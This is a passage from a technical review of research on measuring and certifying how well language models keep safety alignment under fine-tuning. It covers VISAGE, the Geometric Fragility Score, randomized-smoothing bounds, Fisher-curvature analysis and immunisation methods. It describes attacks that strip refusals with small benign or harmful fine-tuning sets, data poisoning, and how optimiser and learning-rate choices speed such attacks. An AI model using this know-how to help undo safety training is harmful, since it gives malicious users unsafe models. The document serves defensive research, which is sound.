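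The columns don't measure quite the same thing, however. Vaccine and SaLoRA are 16 points apart in harmful answers but only 3 in VISAGE, while SaLoRA and the new method are 2 points apart in harmful answers and 24 in VISAGE. So VISAGE measures something about these models that a count of refusals doesn't. Finding out whether it predicts anything would require fine-tuning the four models again and checking whether the one that scored 56.1 stayed safe longer than the one that scored 32.1, which Bach and colleagues did not do.

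Their results also illustrate a limit on any score that a developer computes before release. All the methods except Vaccine started from the same Qwen model, which gave no harmful answers to these requests. That model has a single VISAGE score, but its fine-tuned versions gave harmful answers to between 1.5% and 24.7% of the requests, depending on how carefully the user fine-tuned it.

Researchers don't all compute VISAGE in the same way. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures lost alignment by the drop in VISAGE during fine-tuning. It averages over 100 random directions, where Peng and colleagues used three, and sets the range of perturbations separately for each model. Separate ranges are sensible for following one model through training, but they would be a poor way to rank models, because a fragile model tested with small perturbations could score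 as well as a robust one tested with large perturbations.

*LoX* (2025) offers some support for the idea behind VISAGE, though not for the score itself. Its method pushes a model's weights further in the direction that safety training moved them. The experiments used a Llama 2 model aligned on 65,600 examples and measured how its ASR changed as the weights moved in two directions, one of them the average direction of later fine-tuning. Without LoX, the model was in a narrow region of low ASR, and benign fine-tuning moved it out. With LoX, the model started farther from the edge of the region and stayed safe after being moved the same way. Distance from the edge mattered here, but it was measured in the direction of the actual fine-tuning, which the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know.

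### Small models trained to withstand noise

A different approach is to make some models more resistant to noise and see whether they also become more resistant to fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues did this in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, using 127-million-weight versions of GPT-2. These models had no safety training, so the experiment measured how much of their earlier learning they forgot, not whether they still refused harmful requests.

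Their training method, the Gaussian-augmented optimiser (GO), adds fresh random noise ε to the weights at each step, works out how to improve the noisy model, and applies that improvement to the original weights. It therefore minimises

−E[log p(x | θ + ε)], with ε drawn from a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation 0.01

where x is the training text. A model trained this way has to predict text well throughout a neighbourhood of its weights.

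In the longest run, Chen and colleagues pretrained one model with GO and another with AdamW, a standard optimiser, for 300,000 steps on a collection of web pages. They then fine-tuned both on Alpaca with AdamW and measured the loss on the web text again (a higher loss means worse predictions). The loss rose from 2.94 to 3.49 for the model pretrained with AdamW, and from 2.97 to 3.37 for the model pretrained with GO. The GO model learned the Alpaca data at nearly the same speed, so it didn't forget less merely because it learned less.

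This is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of finished models, since the two models differed only in the noise. But it doesn't show that resistance to noise can rank models that differ in other ways. A shorter experiment by Chen and colleagues comes closer to testing that. They trained six models for 40,000 steps with different methods. These included sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which trains a model to withstand the worst small change to its weights, and continuous dropout, which adds noise to the model's internal signals, each at two strengths. They perturbed each model at random, then separately fine-tuned it on general web text (C4), mathematics or code. The table gives the loss on the original web text at the largest perturbation and the largest fine-tuning distance.

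| Training method | After random noise | After C4 | After mathematics | After code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GO | 3.52 | 6.69 | 4.57 | 5.18 |
| Dropout, strength 0.4 | 3.72 | 7.60 | 7.47 | 7.87 |
| Dropout, strength 0.1 | 4.97 | 10.42 | 11.79 | 11.72 |
| SAM, strength 1.0 | 5.01 | 8.26 | 5.88 | 5.55 |
| SAM, strength 0.1 | 6.62 | 8.64 | 8.10 | 8.21 |
| AdamW | 7.41 | 8.53 | 7.64 | 8.07 |

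Spearman's rank correlation is a convenient way to compare the orders in two columns. If dᵢ is the difference between model i's positions in the two orders and n is the number of models, then

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

which is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite ones and close to 0, on average, for unrelated ones. Between the noise column and the three fine-tuning columns, ρ is 0.60, 0.49 and 0.49. With six models, it would have to reach about 0.89 to meet the usual 5% standard of statistical significance.

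Chen and colleagues' claim of a strict correspondence between noise and forgetting in these data seems too strong. Most of the disagreement comes from the model trained with weak dropout, which withstood noise better than the AdamW model but forgot far more than any other model on all three datasets. Without it, the correlations rise to 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8. But a developer who relied on the noise test could not have known to leave this model out.

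The order also depends on how far fine-tuning moves the weights. At less than a third of the largest distance, the model trained with strong SAM had the lowest loss on all three datasets, slightly ahead of GO. Even at its largest distance, fine-tuning moved the weights only about a hundredth as far as the largest random perturbation, but it did more damage to all six models.

### What a sound ranking test needs

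The test most obviously needs more models. With only four, a random ranking would be perfect 1 time in 24. With ten models, ρ needs to be about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and with twenty about 0.45. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) shows that tests of this size are feasible. Its three experiments tested the effect of slipping harmful examples into the training data, using 24 models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. But the models come from only eight families, and models in a family share much of their training, so they can't count as 24 independent cases. An analysis of VISAGE should also check whether the score ranks models within a family or only tells the families apart.

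The researchers also have to decide in advance whether the outcome is the change in harmfulness or its level after fine-tuning. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that, with LoRA, harmfulness increased on average only in a Llama model with one billion weights. It stayed about the same in two models with eight billion weights, and fell in a Qwen model with four billion weights that had been quite harmful before fine-tuning. The Qwen model did best when judged by the change, but a model can improve a great deal and still be the most harmful of the group. Researchers who look at both outcomes and report only the one that agrees with the score will overstate the score's accuracy.

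Too much fine-tuning can also hide differences between models, as it did when Llama 2 and Vicuna both complied with all 80 requests. Researchers could test each model after one, two, five and ten examples, or find the amount of fine-tuning at which its ASR passes 50%.

Each model then needs several runs with different seeds. A range of nine points over five runs, as in Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 3.9 points. With that much variation, being reasonably confident of a four-point gap between two models requires about eight runs of each. VISAGE also varies with the random directions, so it needs repeated measurements too.

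The prompts used to compute the score should differ from those used to measure the outcome, and preferably come from another source. If a developer has trained a model to refuse requests much like those in AdvBench, the model could do well on both measures without being safer in general. Splitting AdvBench between them wouldn't solve this, because both halves would resemble the training data.

Finally, VISAGE has to rank models better than simple predictors do. The simplest is the starting ASR. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), one aligned model complied with none of the harmful requests at first, but fine-tuning on 100 benign Alpaca examples raised its ASR to 66.96%, and 5,000 examples raised it to 67.88%. A starting ASR of zero therefore doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe after fine-tuning, but a single model can't show whether the starting ASR ranks models better or worse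 than VISAGE does. The most useful comparison would be among models that all start with an ASR near zero.

Size is another simple predictor, and its effect could easily be mistaken for the basin's. Chen and colleagues found that the basins of Qwen2.5-32B were nearly twice as large as those of the 7B version, and they expect larger models to withstand fine-tuning better. However, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that larger models tended to be more severely affected by emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave in unrelated conversations. The ordinary correlation was 0.67 over 13 models, but only two of the 13 showed emergent misalignment consistently, and the paper warns that the two largest models may account for the whole correlation. Both findings may be right, since they concern different outcomes. But if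 VISAGE rises with size, a test has to compare models of similar size, or correct for size, before attributing differences in robustness to the basin.

### A test of a rival score on seven models

*Skin-Deep*, by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), meets more of these requirements than the original test of VISAGE, although it tests a different score. Their Geometric Fragility Score (GFS) also needs no fine-tuning. It compares the internal activations of an aligned model with those of its pretrained version on 500 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones. In each layer ℓ of a model with L layers, they look for a direction that alignment has made prominent, and compute

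GFS = Σ (ℓ/L) × |d_ℓ| × (1 − c_ℓ)

where d_ℓ is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless request along that direction, in standard deviations. The last factor reduces the contribution of a layer if its direction resembles a refusal direction already known from earlier research (c_ℓ is the size of the cosine between them). A higher score is supposed to mean a more fragile model.

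Lee and colleagues scored 16 models, then fine-tuned seven of them with LoRA on 5 to 200 harmless Alpaca examples. They tested each on 50 harmful requests.

| Model | GFS | Compliance before | After 5 examples | After 10 | After 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 2.285 | 4% | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1.899 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 1.670 | 0% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
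| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.597 | 30% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.469 | 84% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.468 | 4% | 2% | 94% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.315 | 2% | 0% | 100% | 68% |

The paper emphasises that Gemma, which had the lowest score, also had the lowest compliance after 200 examples. But every other model was at 100% by then, so the comparison tests only Gemma's place in the order. Gemma's 68% is an average of three runs that ranged from 48% to 80%, and Gemma had been at 100% after 100 and 150 examples.

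The models differ much more after five examples. At that point, the rank correlation with compliance is only about 0.2 for GFS, but about 0.8 for starting compliance, so testing the released model would have predicted the order far better than GFS. Most of that advantage comes from Llama and Mistral, which were already fairly unsafe. Among the five models that started at 4% compliance or less, GFS does slightly better than starting compliance, at about 0.6 against 0.4, but five models are too few for that difference to mean much.

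## What theory can guarantee from random perturbations

The experiments so far involve too few models to settle whether resistance to random noise predicts resistance to fine-tuning. A mathematical proof could do better because it would hold for every dataset. Chen and colleagues give one such guarantee in *Unveiling the Basin-like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. It limits how much safety a model can lose in any fine-tuning, harmful or benign, as long as the weights stay within a certain distance of their starting values, but a single training step can exceed that distance.

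### A bound on the damage from any fine-tuning

Let S(θ) be a model's safety score on a scale from 0 to 1, such as the share of harmful requests that it refuses. The smoothed score is the average over noisy copies of the model:

S̄(θ) = E[S(θ + ε)], with every entry of ε drawn from a Gaussian distribution of standard deviation σ

The noise has the same σ for every weight, whereas VISAGE scales its noise to the size of each layer. Chen and colleagues say the model has a σ-basin if S̄(θ) is no more than a small tolerance below S(θ).

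Now suppose that someone fine-tunes the model from θ₀ to θ₁. The distance between them, D, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights. Chen and colleagues state two theorems, which they call the weak and strong laws of randomised smoothing. The weak law is

S̄(θ₁) ≥ S̄(θ₀) − D / (σ√(2π))

and the strong law, which always gives at least as high a bound, is

S̄(θ₁) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S̄(θ₀)) − D/σ)

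Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is less than z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. Neither formula includes the training data, the learning rate or the optimiser. The theorems hold for any score between 0 and 1, so the model doesn't need a basin. A basin helps only by making S̄(θ₀) high.

The mathematics comes from image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program misclassify it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed that if a program classifies noisy copies of a picture and takes a majority vote, no change below a certain size can alter the result. Chen and colleagues add the noise to the weights instead of the picture.

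### Why smoothing limits the slope

The smoothed score is an average over randomly perturbed copies of the model, so it can't drop suddenly when the weights move by a tiny amount, as the model's own score can. If the weights move by much less than the noise scale σ, the distribution of perturbed copies barely changes, so the average score must stay close to its old value, however erratic the individual scores are.

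To turn this into a number, take a direction u of length 1 and ask how fast S̄ changes as the weights move along it. A result called Stein's lemma, which Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, use for images, gives

slope of S̄ along u = E[(u·ε) S(θ + ε)] / σ²

The formula doesn't contain the slope of S, which could be very large. It contains only an average of scores, each weighted by u·ε, the distance the noise moved that copy in direction u. This distance is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Since S lies between 0 and 1, the weighted average is largest when S is 1 for every copy on the side of the model that u points toward and 0 for every copy on the other side. It then equals σ/√(2π), and dividing by σ² gives 1/(σ√(2π)), the slope in the weak law.

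The strong law also uses the starting score. If 90% of noisy copies refuse, the worst case is a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of fine-tuning, with every copy on the near side refusing and every copy on the far side complying. For 90% of the copies to be on the near side, the boundary must be 1.28σ from the centre. Moving the centre by D brings it D closer to the boundary, and the strong bound is exactly the share of copies still on the near side.

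Cohen and colleagues proved that nobody can certify a distance larger than this bound from the scores under noise alone, because a model that fails just beyond the bound could have the same scores. Improving the bound therefore requires other information about the model.

### How far the guarantee reaches

Chen and colleagues apply the theorems to Qwen2.5-7B, which has about 7.6 billion weights. With noise of σ = 0.003, they found a smoothed safety score of at least 0.9 on AdvBench. They plot the resulting bound as a curve, and putting their two numbers into the formulas gives these values:

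| Distance the weights move | Weak bound | Strong bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 0.003 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 0.00385 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| 0.01 | none | 0.02 |

So the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 once the weights have moved about 0.0038. The noise itself is far longer. Its typical length is σ√n, where n is the number of weights, which comes to about 260, or 68,000 times the distance at which the guarantee falls to 0.5. (Chen and colleagues give 251, which corresponds to an even seven billion weights.)

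The two numbers are so far apart because the noise is spread across billions of directions. Along any one direction chosen in advance, it typically moves the model by only σ, or 0.003, whereas fine-tuning's entire movement is in one direction. Testing with this noise therefore gives little information about how the model behaves 0.07 away in a particular direction, even though the noisy copies are 260 away overall.

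Chen and colleagues measured how far several kinds of further training had moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B.

| Further training | Distance moved | Multiple of 0.00385 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench, learning rate 0.000001 | 0.071 | 18 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.000003 | 0.25 | 65 |
| Alpaca, learning rate 0.00001 | 3.14 | 820 |
| Official version for very long texts | 152 | 39,000 |

At the shortest of these distances, the strong bound is already practically zero. This is unsurprising because Adam, the usual optimiser, can move every weight by about the learning rate in its first step. With a learning rate of one millionth and 7.6 billion weights, that step can cover a total distance of as much as 0.087.

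Chen and colleagues acknowledge that common fine-tuning goes beyond the guaranteed region, whose size they give as 0.01. They note that the bound is a worst case and that ordinary fine-tuning doesn't follow the worst-case direction, so it can usually go much farther before it does harm. That is true, but the theorem is then no longer the reason to expect safety. They also stress that all these distances are less than 251 and hence "within the basin", but the basin describes only random directions. When they searched for the worst-case direction instead, the model lost its abilities after a very short move.

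Better measurements wouldn't extend the guarantee by much. Chen and colleagues estimated the smoothed score from 100,000 sampled answers. Even if all of them had been safe, they could only have concluded with 99% confidence that the smoothed score was at least 0.99995. The bound would then have fallen to 0.5 at a distance of 0.0116. To cover the AdvBench run at the same σ, they would need more than 10¹²⁰ answers.

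More noise would strengthen the guarantee if the model still worked with that much added. For the bound to stay at 0.5 after the AdvBench run, σ would have to be about 0.055 with the smoothed score still at 0.9. But Qwen2.5-7B's coding score fell to zero at a noise level of 0.006. An appendix of the paper gives the σ used for the guarantee as 0.03, ten times the figure in the main text. This is probably a mistake, but even with that value, the bound would fall to 0.5 at a distance of 0.038, about half that of the AdvBench run.

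Larger models tend to have larger basins, and theory suggests that very wide networks can learn a new task with smaller changes to their weights. Chen and colleagues argue that if both trends continue, useful fine-tuning might one day fit inside the guaranteed region. That seems a long way off, since even the nearly doubled basin of Qwen2.5-32B would only raise the 0.0038 to less than 0.008. Even then, the guarantee would help only with users who want to stay in the region, because someone who wants a harmful model can train for longer.

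They add that forgetting becomes extremely unlikely as the smoothed score approaches 1. With σ fixed, the guaranteed distance also grows without limit. But Cohen and colleagues note that Gaussian noise can reach any point in the space, so the score can be exactly 1 only if almost every point gives the same result. A language model with that property would refuse harmful requests at almost every setting of its weights, including settings trained to comply with them.

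### The guarantee covers the noisy model

Both sides of the inequality contain S̄, not S. *Position* (2025), a paper on the gap between certified robustness and security, explains that for classifiers, the certificate applies only to the smoothed version. If an attacker fine-tunes a model and runs it without noise, the theorem does not limit how often the model complies.

The difference between S̄ and S can matter in practice. Without its system prompt, Vicuna refused less often at its original weights than after slight perturbation. A fine-tuned model could be a more extreme case, complying with every request while noisy copies of it mostly refuse. Its smoothed score would be high even though the attacker would have a harmful model.

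An earlier use of smoothed weights avoids this problem because the defender runs the test. *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing* (Bansal, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the owner of an image classifier a way to prove that a stolen copy is theirs. The owner trains the classifier to give chosen wrong labels to a secret set of pictures. To check a suspect copy, the owner adds noise to its weights many times and takes the median accuracy at reproducing those labels. If a thief has moved the weights by less than a known distance, the median can't fall below a known level. A person who downloads a language model, however, decides how to run it and can leave out the noise.

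Bansal and colleagues also found that their watermark was harder to remove than earlier ones even when they tested it without noise, which the theorem didn't guarantee. So training a model to withstand noise can have benefits beyond the certified distance, just as the small GPT-2 models trained with noise forgot less. These results are evidence for the training method, but they don't give a developer a guarantee.

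A company that fine-tunes models for customers and keeps the weights could add noise to the weights before serving the models. Chen and colleagues suggest drawing one noisy copy instead of averaging over many, and they found that one copy performed about as well. They also prove that a single copy will probably score close to the average, but how close depends on the steepest slope of the unsmoothed score, which smoothing was meant to remove. A count of refusals jumps whenever one answer changes, so it has no finite steepest slope to put into the formula.

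Chen and colleagues also argue, without relying on a certified distance, that the damage from random noise should be an upper limit on the damage from benign fine-tuning. Their reason is that benign fine-tuning is meant to improve the model, while noise is not. But fine-tuning improves the model only on the new data, and in their own GPT-2 experiments it did more damage than much larger random perturbations.

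### What a random direction averages away

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer an explanation of why a short step in training can do more harm than a long random one. They measure safety by the average log-probability that a model gives to ideal answers, such as well-phrased refusals. The damage from a change Δ to the weights is the drop in this average. If the original model is already as good as possible by this measure, and Δ is small, then

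damage ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ

where F is the Fisher information matrix. It describes how strongly a small change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities, and it is the average of ∇log p ∇log pᵀ, where ∇log p lists how much each weight affects the log-probability of an answer.

F has n perpendicular directions, called eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue λᵢ that measures how steeply the damage rises. Moving a distance η along eigenvector i does damage of ½λᵢη². The sum of all the eigenvalues is the trace of F. A random direction divides its squared length evenly among the n eigenvectors, on average, so each gets a share of 1/n. The expected damage is therefore

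η² × trace(F) / (2n)

whereas in the worst-case direction it is

η² × λ_max / 2

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. Two imaginary models with a million weights each show how little the average depends on the worst case.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest eigenvalue | 10 | 100 |
| Sum of the other 999,999, all equal | 9,990 | 9,900 |
| Trace | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected damage from a random change of length 0.1 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
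| Damage from the worst change of length 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

A drop of 0.05 in log-probability leaves a refusal with about 95% of its original probability, and a drop of 0.5 leaves it with about 61%. Model B is ten times as fragile in the worst case, yet the average over random directions is the same for both models. Random noise would need a length of 10 to do as much damage to B as the worst change of length 0.1.

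Testing more random directions would help little. The damage varies between directions by about 0.14% of the average for A and 1.4% for B, so an extremely precise experiment could tell the models apart by this spread, but a test that counts refusals among 80 answers can't detect it. Longer perturbations don't help either while the formula holds, because they multiply the damage to both models by the same factor.

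This is a serious objection to ranking models by random noise, but it doesn't prove that such a ranking must fail. If the eigenvalues of different models are distributed in similar proportions, the model with the smaller trace also has the smaller largest eigenvalue, and random noise will rank the two correctly. Models from the same family may roughly meet this condition. The objection also assumes weight changes small enough for ½ΔᵀFΔ to be a good approximation. VISAGE changes the weights by up to half their norm, far beyond that range, and might detect something that the trace misses, though no theorem shows that it does.

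Springer and colleagues use the formula for random directions to argue that updates from benign fine-tuning on an unrelated task are not effectively random. If they were, they would almost entirely miss a small set of safety-sensitive directions and do no harm, but benign fine-tuning often does harm. They also cite an experiment in which removing a particular 3% of a model's weights destroyed its safety, while removing a random 3% had little effect.

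Their evidence that a few directions dominate is weaker than it looks. They estimated F separately for each block of weights, from the gradients of 100 safe answers compressed to 4,096 dimensions, and found that the eigenvalues fell off steeply. But a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 eigenvalues above zero, whatever the model, so if they used one gradient per answer, as their definition implies, at least 3,996 of the 4,096 eigenvalues had to be zero. The steep decline among the other 100 is still evidence, but a larger sample would be more convincing.

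### The Alignment Instability Condition

Springer and colleagues show how training on, say, mathematics can start off in a direction that doesn't affect refusals and later turn towards directions that do.

Imagine a model with two weights that both start at zero. The weight x helps with mathematics, and the refusals depend on y, with damage of ½ × 100 × y². The loss on the mathematics examples is

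L(x, y) = −x − xy

At the start, x is zero, so changing y has no effect on this loss and training increases only x. Once x is above zero, increasing y also lowers the loss, so training increases y too. After a short training time t, x is about t, y is about t²/2, and the damage is about 12.5t⁴, so the damage grows about sixteenfold each time t doubles. It is about 0.001 at t = 0.1, 0.02 at t = 0.2 and 0.3 at t = 0.4.

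The general version replaces x and y with all the weights. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the original model (training moves the weights in the direction −g), let H be the matrix of that loss's second derivatives, and let P be the projection onto the d most sensitive directions of F. The Alignment Instability Condition has three parts:

- Low-rank sensitivity: the d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the others add up to no more than a small number κ.
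- Initial orthogonality: ‖Pg‖ ≤ κ, so training hardly moves in the sensitive directions at first.
- Curvature coupling: ‖F^½PHg‖ ≥ γ, so the path of training bends towards them.

The vector Hg describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along it. If training follows the gradient in infinitely small steps, the weights at time t have moved by

−tg + (t²/2)Hg + terms of order t³

Because of initial orthogonality, −tg contributes almost nothing in the sensitive directions. The movement there comes from (t²/2)Hg, which grows with the square of time. Damage grows with the square of that movement, so it grows with the fourth power of time, as about γ²t⁴/8. (Springer and colleagues' corollary has an additional factor of λ, but their proof ends without it, since γ already takes the steepness of F into account.)

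If safety fails this way, a check early in training can greatly understate the final damage. A quarter of the way through, the model would have suffered only 1/256 of it. If g instead points into the sensitive directions from the start, damage grows with the square of time, and the model would have suffered 1/16 of the final damage by the same point.

### What the fourth-power law needs

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment "structurally inevitable" under their condition, but that conclusion depends on several assumptions and on a proof with a gap.

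The t⁴ law assumes that the original model is optimal, meaning that its answers to safety prompts have exactly the ideal probabilities, so no small change can make it safer. Real models are not optimal. When a model has room to improve, a small change to its weights can raise or lower its safety in direct proportion to the size of the change, and for short training this effect outweighs anything that grows as t⁴. Fine-tuning may then do damage sooner than the law predicts, or make the model safer, as happened when Vicuna was trained on a mixture of harmful and safe examples. An appendix replaces optimality with a weaker assumption, but that also fails if some small change would improve safety in direct proportion to its size.

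The law also assumes tiny steps along the exact gradient. Real training takes a limited number of larger steps, each based on a few examples, and the ten-example attack on Llama 2 took only five steps. Adam rescales the gradient separately for each weight, so its first step can go in quite a different direction from −g, including along sensitive directions that the gradient itself avoids.

The expansion in powers of t also requires smooth functions. Log-probabilities are reasonably smooth, but the ASR can jump after any gradual decline in the probability of refusing. A sudden jump in the ASR is therefore consistent with the law, but it is not evidence for the law over any other smooth decline.

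F changes during training, so the sensitive directions can rotate. Springer and colleagues show that the result still holds if γ is large enough relative to the rate of rotation. If the rotation is faster, their inequality no longer guarantees that the damage grows.

The gap in the proof comes from the terms that ½ΔᵀFΔ leaves out. Springer and colleagues' lower bound on the damage is γ²t⁴/8 minus an error of order t³. When t is small, t³ is much larger than t⁴ (a hundred times larger at t = 0.01), so the bound can be negative, in which case it doesn't guarantee any damage.

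One can partly repair the argument by assuming that the model is optimal and that the first movement has exactly no effect on its safe answers. A t³ term is then impossible, because it would make the damage negative for training run backwards in time, so the damage starts with t⁴. But the t⁴ coefficient depends on both Hg and how the model's log-probabilities curve along g, and these two effects can cancel. Fourth-power growth is therefore plausible in this special case, but a large γ doesn't guarantee it.

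An experiment could test the law directly by recording the log-probability of refusals at many points in a run and checking whether the damage grows sixteenfold when training time doubles. In their experiments, Springer and colleagues instead examine the eigenvalues of F and compare the effects of different fine-tuning datasets.

Even a complete proof wouldn't give developers a task-agnostic score, because g and H come from the fine-tuning loss, which depends on the fine-tuning data. Developers can estimate the eigenvalues of F without that data, from the released model and a set of safe answers.

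## Measures based on curvature and training speed

The Fisher matrix describes how fast a model's safe answers deteriorate as its weights change. Some researchers instead start from the loss an attacker wants to reduce, which is high while the model assigns low probability to the harmful answers in a fine-tuning dataset. They try to predict how many training steps the attacker will need, which is the usual measure of tamper resistance.

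### Why high curvature slows training

Suppose the loss is ½λw², where w is the only weight and λ is the curvature. The gradient is λw, so a step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If η is greater than 2/λ, each step overshoots the minimum and leaves w farther from it, so high curvature requires a low learning rate.

In plain gradient descent, all the weights share one learning rate, η, which is limited by the largest curvature, L. Take a loss with a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. With η = 1/L = 1/100, a single step removes all the error in the steep direction but only 1% of the error in the shallow one. Shrinking the shallow error to a tenth of its original size takes about 229 steps. If the steep direction has a curvature of 10,000 instead, η falls to 1/10,000 and the same progress takes about 23,000 steps.

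Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, apply general results of this kind to harmful fine-tuning. Let D be the distance from the released weights to the weights the attacker wants. Gradient descent with η = 1/L is sure to find a point where the gradient is no longer than ε within about

(LD/ε)² steps

If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), Nesterov's accelerated method, which has the best possible rate for methods that use only gradients, is sure to bring the loss within ε of its minimum in about

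√(2LD²/ε) steps

Quadrupling L multiplies the upper bound on the number of steps needed by 16 in the general case and by 2 in the convex case, but a particular run may need far fewer steps than the bound. L and D are properties of the harmful loss, so calculating them requires harmful data.

The theory assumes that the attacker picks the best learning rate, and in practice this choice greatly affects how many steps an attack takes. Rosati and colleagues trained an ordinary Llama 3.1 model on hazardous biology until it scored 60% on a test. Training took 93 steps at a learning rate of one millionth and 10 steps at a rate 30 times higher. A step count therefore depends on the tester's choice of learning rate as well as on the model, unless the tester has searched for the fastest rate that works.

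### A bound that starts from the weights

To get closer to a measure that needs no data, Rosati and colleagues use the largest singular value of a weight matrix, which is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The second derivatives of the loss form a matrix called the Hessian. Some of its blocks are products ABC, where B is one of the model's weight matrices, and for these they prove

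largest curvature ≥ σ(A) × σ₁(B) × σ(C) × cos θ₁ × cos θ₂

Here σ₁(B) is the largest singular value of B, σ(A) and σ(C) are singular values of A and C, and the two angles describe how well the matrices are aligned. If σ₁(B) grows a thousandfold and everything else stays the same, the minimum curvature grows a thousandfold too.

Rosati and colleagues present this as a way to control curvature using the weight matrices alone. A developer can compute σ₁(B) quickly and without data. But in the three-layer network they use as an example, A and C depend on how the neurons respond to a particular input. If those factors are small or the matrices line up badly, a large σ₁(B) guarantees only a small amount of curvature. The singular values are one part of a task-agnostic score, and estimating curvature from them still takes some data.

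Rosati and colleagues used the bound to build a defence, SpecDef, not to rank ordinary models. SpecDef multiplies the 25 largest singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers and cancels the effect elsewhere in the model. Even with a multiplier of a billion, scores on five benchmarks changed by no more than one point. With a multiplier of 10,000, attempts to retrain Llama 3.1 on hazardous biology wrecked the model within about ten steps at every learning rate they tried. (Benign fine-tuning suffers too, since the method slows training on any data.)

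Smaller multipliers can speed up training instead. When the attacker used Muon, a recent optimiser, a multiplier of 1,000 cut the average number of steps from 316 to 140 at one learning rate, though the three runs varied widely. Rosati and colleagues explain that higher curvature can come with larger gradients, which speed up training as long as the steps don't diverge. This complicates ranking ordinary models by their singular values. These values probably differ between models by factors much smaller than the multipliers that reliably stop training, and within that range, the model with higher curvature may retrain faster.

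### Condition numbers

*Model immunisation* means making a released model hard to fine-tune for a harmful purpose while keeping it easy to fine-tune for others. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, measure it with the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. It was 100 and then 10,000 in the two-direction example. For a suitably bowl-shaped loss, gradient descent satisfies

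‖wₜ − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ ‖w₀ − w\*‖²

where wₜ is the position after t steps and w\* is the minimum. A large κ makes the right-hand side shrink slowly.

Their definition covers a simple attack. The model is a matrix θ that transforms each input, and the attacker leaves θ alone and trains only a linear layer on top. If the rows of X are the inputs in a dataset and K = XᵀX, the Hessian is θᵀKθ. They call the model immunised if it meets three conditions:

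- On the harmful dataset, κ is much larger with θ than with the raw inputs.
- On the pretraining dataset, κ is no larger with θ than with the raw inputs.
- The model still does its original task about as well.

The relative immunisation ratio combines the two conditions on κ:

RIR = [κ_harm(θ) / κ_harm(raw)] ÷ [κ_pre(θ) / κ_pre(raw)]

and should be far above 1.

Because K appears in the Hessian, the condition number κ depends on the data. Suppose θ multiplies the first of two unrelated features by 10. This raises κ from 1 to 100 for a dataset in which both features vary equally, but lowers it from 100 to 1 for a dataset in which the second feature has 100 times the variance of the first. The same model therefore hinders training on one dataset and helps it on the other, so κ can't be calculated from the model alone. Zheng and colleagues also show that if the harmful and pretraining data vary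 along the same directions in the same order of importance, no θ can raise κ for one and lower it for the other.

Their method achieved a ratio of 356 on house-price data. They also immunised two image classifiers, using photographs of cars and of different countries as stand-ins for harmful data. The ratios were about 35 and 41 for a vision transformer, and 3.5 and 8.7 for ResNet18, an older kind of network. ResNet18 also lost between three and six points of accuracy on its original task. They did not test language models. In the linear case, an invertible θ loses no information, so the attacker can eventually reach the same solution as before immunisation.

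### Plateaus

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that the formula with κ gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance. They call a large condition number "necessary but not sufficient" for slow training. In the example with curvatures of 100 and 1, an attacker whose error lies entirely in the steep direction finishes in one step, even though κ is 100.

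They prove a lower bound on the remaining loss, which stays high when κ is large and the gradients during training are small. A region with small gradients is a plateau, where each step makes little progress. Their method, BECON, trains a model on refusals and tries to create such a plateau around it. At each stage, it takes a trial step of length ρ in the direction that reduces the harmful loss fastest. The loss falls by about ρ times the length of the gradient, and BECON penalises that fall. It also tries to raise κ, using gradients from small groups of harmful examples in place of the extreme curvatures, which take more compute to calculate.

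Nguyen and colleagues tested the two parts separately on Llama-2-7B, fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples, 80% of them mathematics problems and 20% harmful. Without either part, 23.9% of the model's answers to malicious prompts were harmful. Raising κ alone reduced this to 20.1%, the plateau alone to 10.4%, and both together to 3.7%. Raising the condition number therefore had little effect by itself, at least in the approximate form that BECON uses.

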